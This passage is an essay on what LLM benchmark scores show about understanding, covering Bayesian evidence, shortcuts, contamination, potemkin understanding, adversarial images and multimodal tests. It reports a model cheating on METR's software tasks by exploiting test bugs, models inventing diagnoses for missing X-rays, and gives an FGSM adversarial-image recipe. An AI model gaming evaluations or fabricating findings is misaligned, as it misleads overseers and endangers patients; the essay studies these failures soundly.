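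The reply also works only for open-ended tests such as long, free conversation, where a table would need an enormous number of entries. A table for a published benchmark with 1,000 fixed questions needs only 1,000 entries, which fit easily on a phone. Developers don't build such tables on purpose, but an LLM's training data may have included the questions. The section on language and reasoning benchmarks covers this problem.

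### What a score is evidence for

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's opinion. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the score = odds before the score × (chance of the score with understanding ÷ chance of the score without it)

Suppose the doctor first thinks the kidney chatbot is as likely to understand as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. If 90% of those who understand kidney disease would reach the chatbot's score and 10% of those who don't would too, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, and her odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the chatbot gave the same answers but 80% of those who don't understand could reach its score, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.8, and her odds would rise only to 9 to 8, a probability of about 53%.

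A fail would change her odds much more than a pass. On the exam that 80% can pass without understanding, the chance of failing is 10% with understanding and 20% without, so a fail would lower her odds from even to 1 to 2. Mitchell can therefore treat odd errors as serious evidence and high scores as weak evidence without applying a double standard.

More exams help only if they are independent. Ten passes on unrelated exams this easy would combine to give odds of about 3.2 to 1. If the chatbot passed all ten because its training data covered the same question banks, the ten passes would provide little more evidence than one.

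Most of the dispute over benchmarks is about how likely a system is to reach a given score without understanding. Examiners have a fair idea of this likelihood for human candidates, because a student who hasn't understood kidneys can memorise only so much, and examiners have watched many such students fail. The same limits don't apply to an LLM, which has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. An LLM may also find shortcuts, which are features of the test that let it predict the answer without the ability being tested. Poundstone's *Horse sense about AI* discusses Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. No data on schoolchildren would have predicted how he got his answers. Researchers can't measure the likelihood by counting how many machines pass without understanding, because they would first need to know which machines don't understand.

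Researchers can set a lower bound on how well a system can score without understanding by testing programs that everyone agrees understand nothing. Jones and Bergen entered one such program, the 1960s chatbot Eliza, in their Turing test. Participants picked Eliza as the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than they picked GPT-4o, a far more capable model that was not told to play a character. GPT-4.5 scored much higher, at 73%, but some other system without understanding might do better than Eliza.

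The two claims were confused again in February 2026. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered the title's question with "The evidence is clear." In a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that "benchmark success per se does not entail general intelligence". But success could be good evidence of intelligence without entailing it. The exchange was about intelligence, but the same logic applies to understanding. Marcus comes closer to the question of evidence in his introductory note to the article, where he calls benchmarks "often gameable". If they are, a system is more likely to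 score highly without having the ability being tested.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues grant that LLMs have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. These solutions seem to me better evidence of understanding than most exam results, because nobody had a solution that the model could have stored. They make it less likely that the model succeeded without understanding, though by an unknown amount. But many people would say that a chess program doesn't understand chess, even when it searches millions of positions and finds a move no one has played.

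Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers build LLMs to produce the signals that people take as signs of thought, and that using the same tests to build and judge a system is circular. Medical students also train for their exams, but their results still mean something because they usually have to learn some medicine to improve. An engineer who adjusts billions of weights towards humanlike answers may get them in other ways. The scores still have some value, but the objection is a good reason to doubt estimates of the second chance that are based on human candidates.

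Critics are also accused of moving the goalposts, sometimes unfairly. It is reasonable to give a test less weight after learning that a program can pass it by brute calculation, because that is new information about how easy the test is to pass without understanding. Goldstein and Stanovsky describe how researchers used chess as a benchmark for nearly fifty years, turned to Go once programs had beaten everyone at chess, and then lost interest in Go as well. They find the same pattern in a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, which fewer developers used after scores levelled off near the top. Wounded pride may explain some of this, and critics would have a stronger case if they said in advance which results would change their minds.

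No benchmark score will convince some people that an LLM understands. Anyone who agrees with Searle that no program is sufficient for understanding, and who thinks an LLM is only a program, starts with zero odds that it understands. Bayesian updating multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, so they stay at zero.

### The Eliza effect

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published the program Eliza at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what the user typed, swapping "my" for "your", and fitting the rest into a template. If the user typed that she was unhappy, it could ask how long she had been unhappy, and it would have done the same with a nonsense word in place of "unhappy". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked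 him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The tendency to credit a computer with much more understanding than its output warrants is now called the Eliza effect.

According to the linguist Emily Bender, people make sense of what others say by working out what they believe and intend. They do this so automatically that they can't stop when the words come from a machine, such as an LLM. Bender (2024) concludes that the coherence of a model's text is "in the eye of the beholder", because the reader imagines a mind behind the words. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the label "AI" encourages a related mistake by making separate systems, such as protein predictors, chess programs and chatbots, look like one thing that can learn anything.

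If Bender is right about readers, a user's feeling that the chatbot understood her has almost no value as evidence. She would probably have the feeling whether or not the chatbot understood, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to one. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged, so the feeling doesn't count against the machine either. Noema's *The Model Is The Message* makes this point about LaMDA, a chatbot that Google engineer Blake Lemoine believed to be a person. Unlike Eliza, LaMDA composed new sentences in response to the conversation, and a user's projection doesn't show that it lacked understanding. Exam scores are also less exposed to this effect than impressions are, because a marker with an answer key can award a point for the right drug dose without forming any impression of the chatbot.

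Bender's critics point out that people also have only behaviour to go on when judging whether a colleague understands, say, kidney disease. Salvaggio reports that Chen and colleagues say people cannot know the inner experience of an LLM, just as they cannot know that of another human being. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, raises a related complaint about *Undark* magazine's interviews with Bender and four other experts. Most of them held that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different, and Bender's reason was that humans attach meaning to words. Downes suspects that none of them knows how humans do that.

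The comparison is partly fair, but people have some evidence besides behaviour. The doctor knows that she understands kidney disease, and that her colleague has the same kind of brain and learned in much the same way, so their similar answers probably come from a similar process. She can't assume this about an LLM. Miller, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, compares LLMs to dogs in the Hindustan Times' *If You Want to Understand AI, Get a Dog*. People bred dogs for thousands of years to read human signals and to be easy to read in return, which gives owners a strong illusion that dogs think like people. Developers have shaped LLMs for the same two qualities in a few years. Miller wants researchers to study LLMs as biologists study animals, by asking what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it developed, what it is for and how it compares across species.

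Requiring a human brain for understanding would be too strict. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that a Martian who learned to speak a human language would deserve as much credit for knowing it as a human speaker, even if the mechanism were entirely different. Most people would probably agree, but they would also know something about how the Martian had learned. A Martian who picked up English from a few years of living among people would have heard only a tiny fraction of the number of sentences in an LLM's training data, so stored phrases would be a much less likely explanation of its fluency.

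## What scores on language and reasoning benchmarks measure

Researchers can't tell from a score how easily a system could have reached it without understanding, so they study how systems get their answers. They have found several ways to answer correctly that have little to do with the ability a test is named after.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to LLM benchmarks by separating the ability from the task and the scoring rule. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the scoring rule counts answers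 that exactly match the key. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths but are more doubtful of it as a test of logical reasoning.

For "Measuring What Matters", 29 experts reviewed 445 articles on LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models, so readers often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Just over half of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested.

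A benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was, so these figures don't show that half of all benchmarks are bad. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and two experts who read the same article agreed only moderately. But it shows how easily a benchmark's name can overstate what it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a developer who reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

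### Shortcuts

Ivan Habernal and colleagues introduced a test of reasoning about arguments in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. The solver has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The other is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim. Choosing correctly seems to require knowing what a monopoly is and that Google is a search engine.

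In a 2018 competition, all but one of the systems scored 60% or less, where guessing would give 50%. Then BERT, a language model Google released that year, reached 77% in its best run, compared with an average of 79.8% for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found BERT's score suspicious because nobody had given it the background knowledge the task seemed to need.

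Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a clue to the correct answer. In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and picking that warrant was right 61% of the time. Other common words, such as "is" and "are", gave weaker clues. They then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims or the reasons. It still reached 71% accuracy, although nobody can work out which warrant supports an argument without seeing the argument.

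Niven and Kao removed the clues by adding a second copy of every item, with the claim reversed and the other warrant correct. A system that chooses by the wording of the warrants will choose the same one in both copies, so it will get one right and one wrong. On this balanced version, BERT averaged 50% and its best run reached 53%. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for this test, but BERT had only 1,210 training examples, so the result is little evidence of what a model could learn from more data.

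Habernal and colleagues had nearly found this themselves. They had doubled their training data in the same way, and their networks then did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that the task could not be solved from the words alone, which turned out to be true only of the doubled version.

Other tests from the same period had similar problems. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average score of sixteen programs more than halved. In the HANS test, which Tom McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, a program has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT usually answered yes if the two shared the same words, even when their order changed the meaning, as in "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer."

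### Changing the names and numbers

Another way to look for shortcuts is to change details that shouldn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored well above their typical score on the new versions when given the original questions, as one would expect if some of those questions had been in the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, did only negligibly worse on the new versions.

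Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasize how much scores varied between versions of the test. One model scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. This is weak evidence of fragile reasoning, because luck alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the expected gap between its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions each would be about 18 points.

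GSM-Symbolic reports that adding an irrelevant remark to math word problems lowered every model's score, by more than 65% in the worst case. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a much smaller model from Meta subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also fell significantly. Seeing eight worked versions of the same question first didn't help most of the models.

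School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a pupil might also suspect that the small kiwis should be subtracted. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models' answers with those they would expect from a pupil who understood the maths, not with real pupils' answers. The models also date from 2024, so these scores don't describe current systems.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026) found a similar habit. The researchers set problems in which the usual method no longer applies, and worked out in advance which wrong numbers a model would give if it used that method anyway. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations gave exactly those numbers. This match is better evidence of a shortcut than a low score would be, because random slips would not produce the same wrong numbers so often.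 Turning on reasoning improved every model but didn't remove the problem.

### Contamination and faulty questions

Contamination means that a system's training data included test questions or their answers. It can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of public text and many benchmarks are public.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of twelve open-source projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model doesn't see. Companies routinely reported their scores when they released a new model. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

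OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. One required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, which is close to what the best models already scored.

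Some models had solved problems that should have been almost impossible, including 31 that OpenAI counted for its own GPT-5.2. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the problem description, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

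Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, and contamination makes them look better. A score of 80% could include both errors, and nobody could tell from it how large either was. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI sells some of the models that these benchmarks rank, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

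Over eight months, the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated pipeline had flagged 27.4% of those tasks as broken, while a team of engineers had flagged 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made less than five months earlier.

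If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. One likely reason is that some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers reported this fault more than twice as often as the pipeline did.

### Exploiting the scorer

A model can also raise its score by exploiting flaws in the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids.

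METR calculated three time horizons from the same model behaviour, changing only how it scored cheating. Its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

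An employer who wants to know whether a model can build software learns little from a score the model got by exploiting a weakness in the test, even though finding that weakness may take a lot of skill and perhaps some understanding of how the test works. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, which would make scores from different setups harder to compare.

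### Potemkin understanding

Even a test with sound questions, no contamination and an accurate score might not show that a model understands. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams for people test only a small fraction of what a person could get wrong. A teacher might ask a pupil to define a haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. If the pupil says five, eight and five, all the haikus she writes will probably be wrong in the same way. If she gives the right definition, the teacher can be fairly confident that she can recognise and write haikus, because people misunderstand them in only a few, predictable ways.

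Mancoridis and colleagues put this argument in mathematical terms. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. They call the set of interpretations that people can have *F*ₕ. A keystone is a smallest set of questions, *S*, that meets this condition:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

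Any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the right interpretation of the concept. An LLM, however, might have an interpretation that no person would have. It could agree with the right one on every keystone question and differ from it elsewhere, so the model would pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An exam that is valid for people is therefore valid for LLMs only if LLMs misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

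GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it was then asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. Asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

To find out how common this is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first had to define a concept, and the definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. It then had to use the concept in three ways:

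- It classified examples, for instance by deciding whether a pair of words is a slant rhyme.
- It generated an example that met certain conditions, such as a game in which one particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- It edited an example, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.40 for both generating and editing, and 0.55 for classifying. A model that guesses between yes and no gets half of the answers wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying to make guessing equal to 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, did better than average at classifying and worse at editing.

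In a second experiment, when a model answered a benchmark question correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues had it write related questions, answer them and grade its answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers on purpose, to check that it didn't mark everything as correct. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which gives a rate of 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because it doesn't include mistakes that a model marks as correct.

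The logical part of the argument seems right, and it explains why a medical exam could be a good test of doctors but a poor test of the kidney chatbot. The experiments are less conclusive, because every mistake counts as a sign of misunderstanding. A person who understands haikus sometimes miscounts a syllable. By the formal definition, that slip would mean that her interpretation isn't *f*\*, and therefore that she doesn't understand haikus.

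The experiments also need evidence that people who can define these concepts would use them better than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no such person would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. The human advantage seems obvious for rhymes, but less obvious for the psychology questions, in which the models had to find biases in Reddit posts and agree with the judgement of behavioural scientists. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy, continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it, might do badly at this too.

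A correct definition may also be unusually weak evidence that a model trained on text understands a concept, because the training data contain so many definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models with deliberately false definitions of software terms. Every model accepted 69 of the false definitions. Sometimes a model noted the problem in its written reasoning and still accepted the definition. Some changes, such as leaving out the phrase "in a primary element", were small enough that a hurried engineer might miss them.

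The models in the 2025 experiments are now old, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar test on five newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the usual version of an ARC puzzle, a model works out a rule from examples and applies it once. The five models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles this way. Beger and colleagues also asked them to write the rule as a program, judge examples, create an example, repair one and work backwards from an output. The models passed all five of these additional tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

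Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. To separate this effect from real inconsistency, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials that repeated a single task five times. Most of the failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, with slightly more when the model had to switch between uses of the same rule. Beger and colleagues mostly used low reasoning settings, so the models might do better with more time.

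Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct and its answer to another task was wrong, the program and the answer matched only about 21% of the time. But a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, so this figure shows little more than that the models made mistakes.

### How far newer models have improved

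Defenders of the models can point out that many of these failures have disappeared or become rarer. GPT-4o could already handle new numbers in 2024. In another experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues had models judge whether examples they had just produced were examples of a concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), researchers altered stories that test whether a reader can work out what a character believes. The reasoning models failed completely on only two of the modifications.

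These improvements count against the claim that LLMs can only repeat familiar wording. A model that depended on the exact phrasing of a story would fail far more of the altered versions. The improvements are weaker evidence of understanding, because an altered test works only until developers know about it. Once researchers publish the kiwi question, developers can train models on thousands of problems with irrelevant remarks. A model might then ignore the remark about the kiwis' size because it has learned that such remarks are usually traps. Researchers can deal with this by keeping some changes secret, or by testing for an error that nobody has published.

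### People use shortcuts too

Another reply is that critics expect more of models than of people. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) compares how reasoning models work to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking, the quick, automatic kind that people rely on for much of the day. The paper also calls it odd to demand that these models solve problems that most people couldn't reason through without mistakes.

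People also take shortcuts. If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Few would conclude that they don't understand the story. On the argument test that BERT seemed to do well on, untrained people also got about a fifth of the questions wrong.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single silly mistake as proof that a model understands nothing. But it doesn't show that the scores measure understanding, because examiners write questions to block the shortcuts that people take. Most examiners would not expect a candidate to combine many small clues in the wording, of which "not" is only the strongest, and score 77% without following the arguments.

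### New mathematics

LLMs have solved open problems, as even Quattrociocchi and colleagues grant, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain this. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation for the gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, because the problems were new that year.

It can be hard to tell whether a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead done a useful literature search. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that hosts the list, replied that it had only found published solutions he hadn't known about.

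A mathematical result that is really new avoids several problems with benchmarks. No answer key can leak, and mathematicians can check the proof line by line or, if someone writes it in a formal language, with a program such as Lean. A proof also tests whether a model can apply definitions as well as state them. A long proof may apply the same definition dozens of times, and one wrong application can ruin it. A model that could define a concept but misapplied it 40% of the time would rarely finish such a proof unless it could find and correct its mistakes.

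New proofs by LLMs are hard to compare with benchmark scores. Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom say how many others the models tried, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. A person may also have chosen a suitable problem or discarded bad attempts. Mathematics suits LLMs unusually well because developers can check many answers automatically and train models on the results. They can't do that as easily for the advice a kidney patient needs. New proofs are therefore strong evidence of a model's grasp of mathematics but much weaker evidence of its grasp of anything else.

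## Vision and game-playing

Mitchell took many of her examples from programs that recognise pictures or play games. These programs are useful for testing the second step of her argument, that a system that understood its input as people do would not fail when the input changed slightly. Experimenters can alter a photograph by an exact amount, or move one object on a game screen, and compare the system's response with a person's.

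### How to make an adversarial image

The algorithm that adjusts a network's weights first calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this calculation against a finished network. They left the weights alone and changed the picture, in four steps:

1. Give the network a photograph, *x*, and calculate its error, *J*, for the correct label, *y*.
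2. A colour photograph is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. For each number, calculate how fast the error would rise if that number increased. These slopes together are the gradient of the error.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope: +1 if increasing the number would raise the error, and −1 if decreasing it would.
4. Multiply the signs by a tiny amount, ε, and add the result to the photograph.

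With θ for the network's weights, the altered picture is:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

The best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, is a photograph of a panda. The network labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. People can't see the difference, because the change to each pixel was about the smallest that an ordinary image file can record.

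Such tiny changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose a network's score for "panda" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture, with weights all of the same size, *m*. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If each one moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by 150,000 × ε*m*. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by only about √150,000 × ε*m*, or 390 × ε*m*. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though more complicated, behave enough like a weighted sum for the attack to succeed.

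Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial images as a sign that classifiers were not learning "the true underlying concepts", and compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village a decade before Mancoridis and colleagues used the same metaphor. The explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial images makes their conclusion less certain. A network might have a good concept of a panda and still be easy to fool because of how it adds up the evidence from the pixels.

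Developers can defend a network by including adversarial images in its training. In one network for reading handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but later researchers found stronger attacks that take many small steps. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that still labeled 74% of a collection of small photographs correctly under a standard set of attacks, while the best networks label nearly all of the unaltered photographs correctly. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% with further scaling, and estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

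### Patterns that people don't use

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial images exploit real patterns. They made invisible alterations to photographs until a network gave each one a randomly chosen wrong label, so that it might label a dog as a cat. They then relabelled each photograph with the network's mistake and trained a new network on the result. Most of these labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network still labelled 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, in a test with ten categories where guessing would give 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs.

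A network that responds to these patterns is using good evidence, so it is unfair to say that it has only memorised noise. But a person who understands what a cat is also knows that some things could change while the animal stayed the same. The experiment gives no evidence that the network distinguishes the cat from the faint patterns that usually come with it.

Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone offered a different reply in the same year. They showed people images that had fooled a network and asked them to guess which of two labels the network had chosen. Nearly all participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone pointed out that the network had to choose from a fixed list of objects, so it could not answer that an image looked like a bus but wasn't one. A person who sees a face in a cloud would also seem confused if they had to choose from a list on which "face" was the closest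 answer.

This reply works best for the images Zhou and Firestone mostly used, strange patterns that an attacker generated from scratch. Nobody can look at the altered panda and guess "gibbon". Marin Dujmović and colleagues reported in 2020 that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied a lot between images, and depended heavily on which wrong labels the experimenters offered.

### Elephants, textures and shapes

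Some failures happen without an attacker. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one photograph into another of a living room, where a program had already found a chair, a cup and a book. As they moved the elephant around, the program sometimes missed it or labelled it a chair. When the elephant was in some positions, the program no longer found the cup or the book, and it labelled the chair a couch.

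Rosenfeld and colleagues then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in small steps. By a fairly loose standard, 20.6% of the positions disturbed the detection of the original objects. When they counted only positions in which the pasted object covered none of the others, the figure was 4.5%. The long-distance effect that Mitchell described was therefore real but uncommon, and most disruptions occurred when one object partly hid another. They also found a mechanism, in which features of an object's surroundings affected how a program classified it. The program labelled a half-hidden cat a zebra, then labelled it correctly once they blanked out everything except the cat.

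Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, looked for a more general difference between people and networks. They made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, chose it 22.1% of the time. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which texture is often enough to identify the object. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet's test photographs.

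ResNet-50 could also learn shapes. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and the network's preference for shape rose to 81%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a preference of 87% for a much larger network, compared with 96% for people. However, in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4V, which takes both images and text, had one of the weakest shape preferences of the models compared.

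These percentages are less informative than they look. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the elephant skin also covered the background, which gave texture an advantage when the networks classified the images. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have pushed them towards shape.

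Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away much of the texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% on the shuffled pictures, so most of the gap between the first network and people came from its training.

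A test of overall shape needs pictures in which local details can't help. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures, each pair made from one set of sixteen square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network passes only if it recognises both. Two networks with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, passed 24% and 78% of these pairs, so their ImageNet scores did not predict the difference. The best networks came close to human performance, which shows that some networks now use the arrangement of an object's parts much as people do.

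### Answering without the picture

Developers now connect LLMs to image-processing networks so that one model can answer questions about photographs, charts and X-rays. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models use the images by removing them from six benchmarks. The four leading models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their scores on average.

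GPT-5.1 correctly answered 76% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, with the pictures and 48% without them, so it seems to have kept 63% of its score. That figure needs a correction for guessing, which *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) makes by subtracting the chance score from both results. Each question had four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. Above that level, the model scored 51 points with the pictures and 23 without, so it kept 45%.

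Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its picture. About a quarter of MMMU-Pro remained, and GPT-5.1 still answered 67.1% of those questions correctly, which is good evidence that it used the pictures. On a microscopy test, though, its score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Part of that drop probably comes from the filtering, which removes questions that a model guesses correctly from the text and keeps those it guesses wrong.

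In their most worrying result, they trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading image-and-text models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model that has never received an X-ray cannot understand one, so a high score on this benchmark is very weak evidence that any model understands X-rays. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, lists several ways a question can give its answer away. For instance, the text may contain most of the decisive facts, or a well-informed reader may rule out the other options.

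Students use the same tricks in exams, as *VMMU* (2025) notes about a similar Vietnamese test, but a student would notice that the picture was missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked models questions such as what fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching the image, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses included melanoma and heart attacks. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could still give her a frightening diagnosis.

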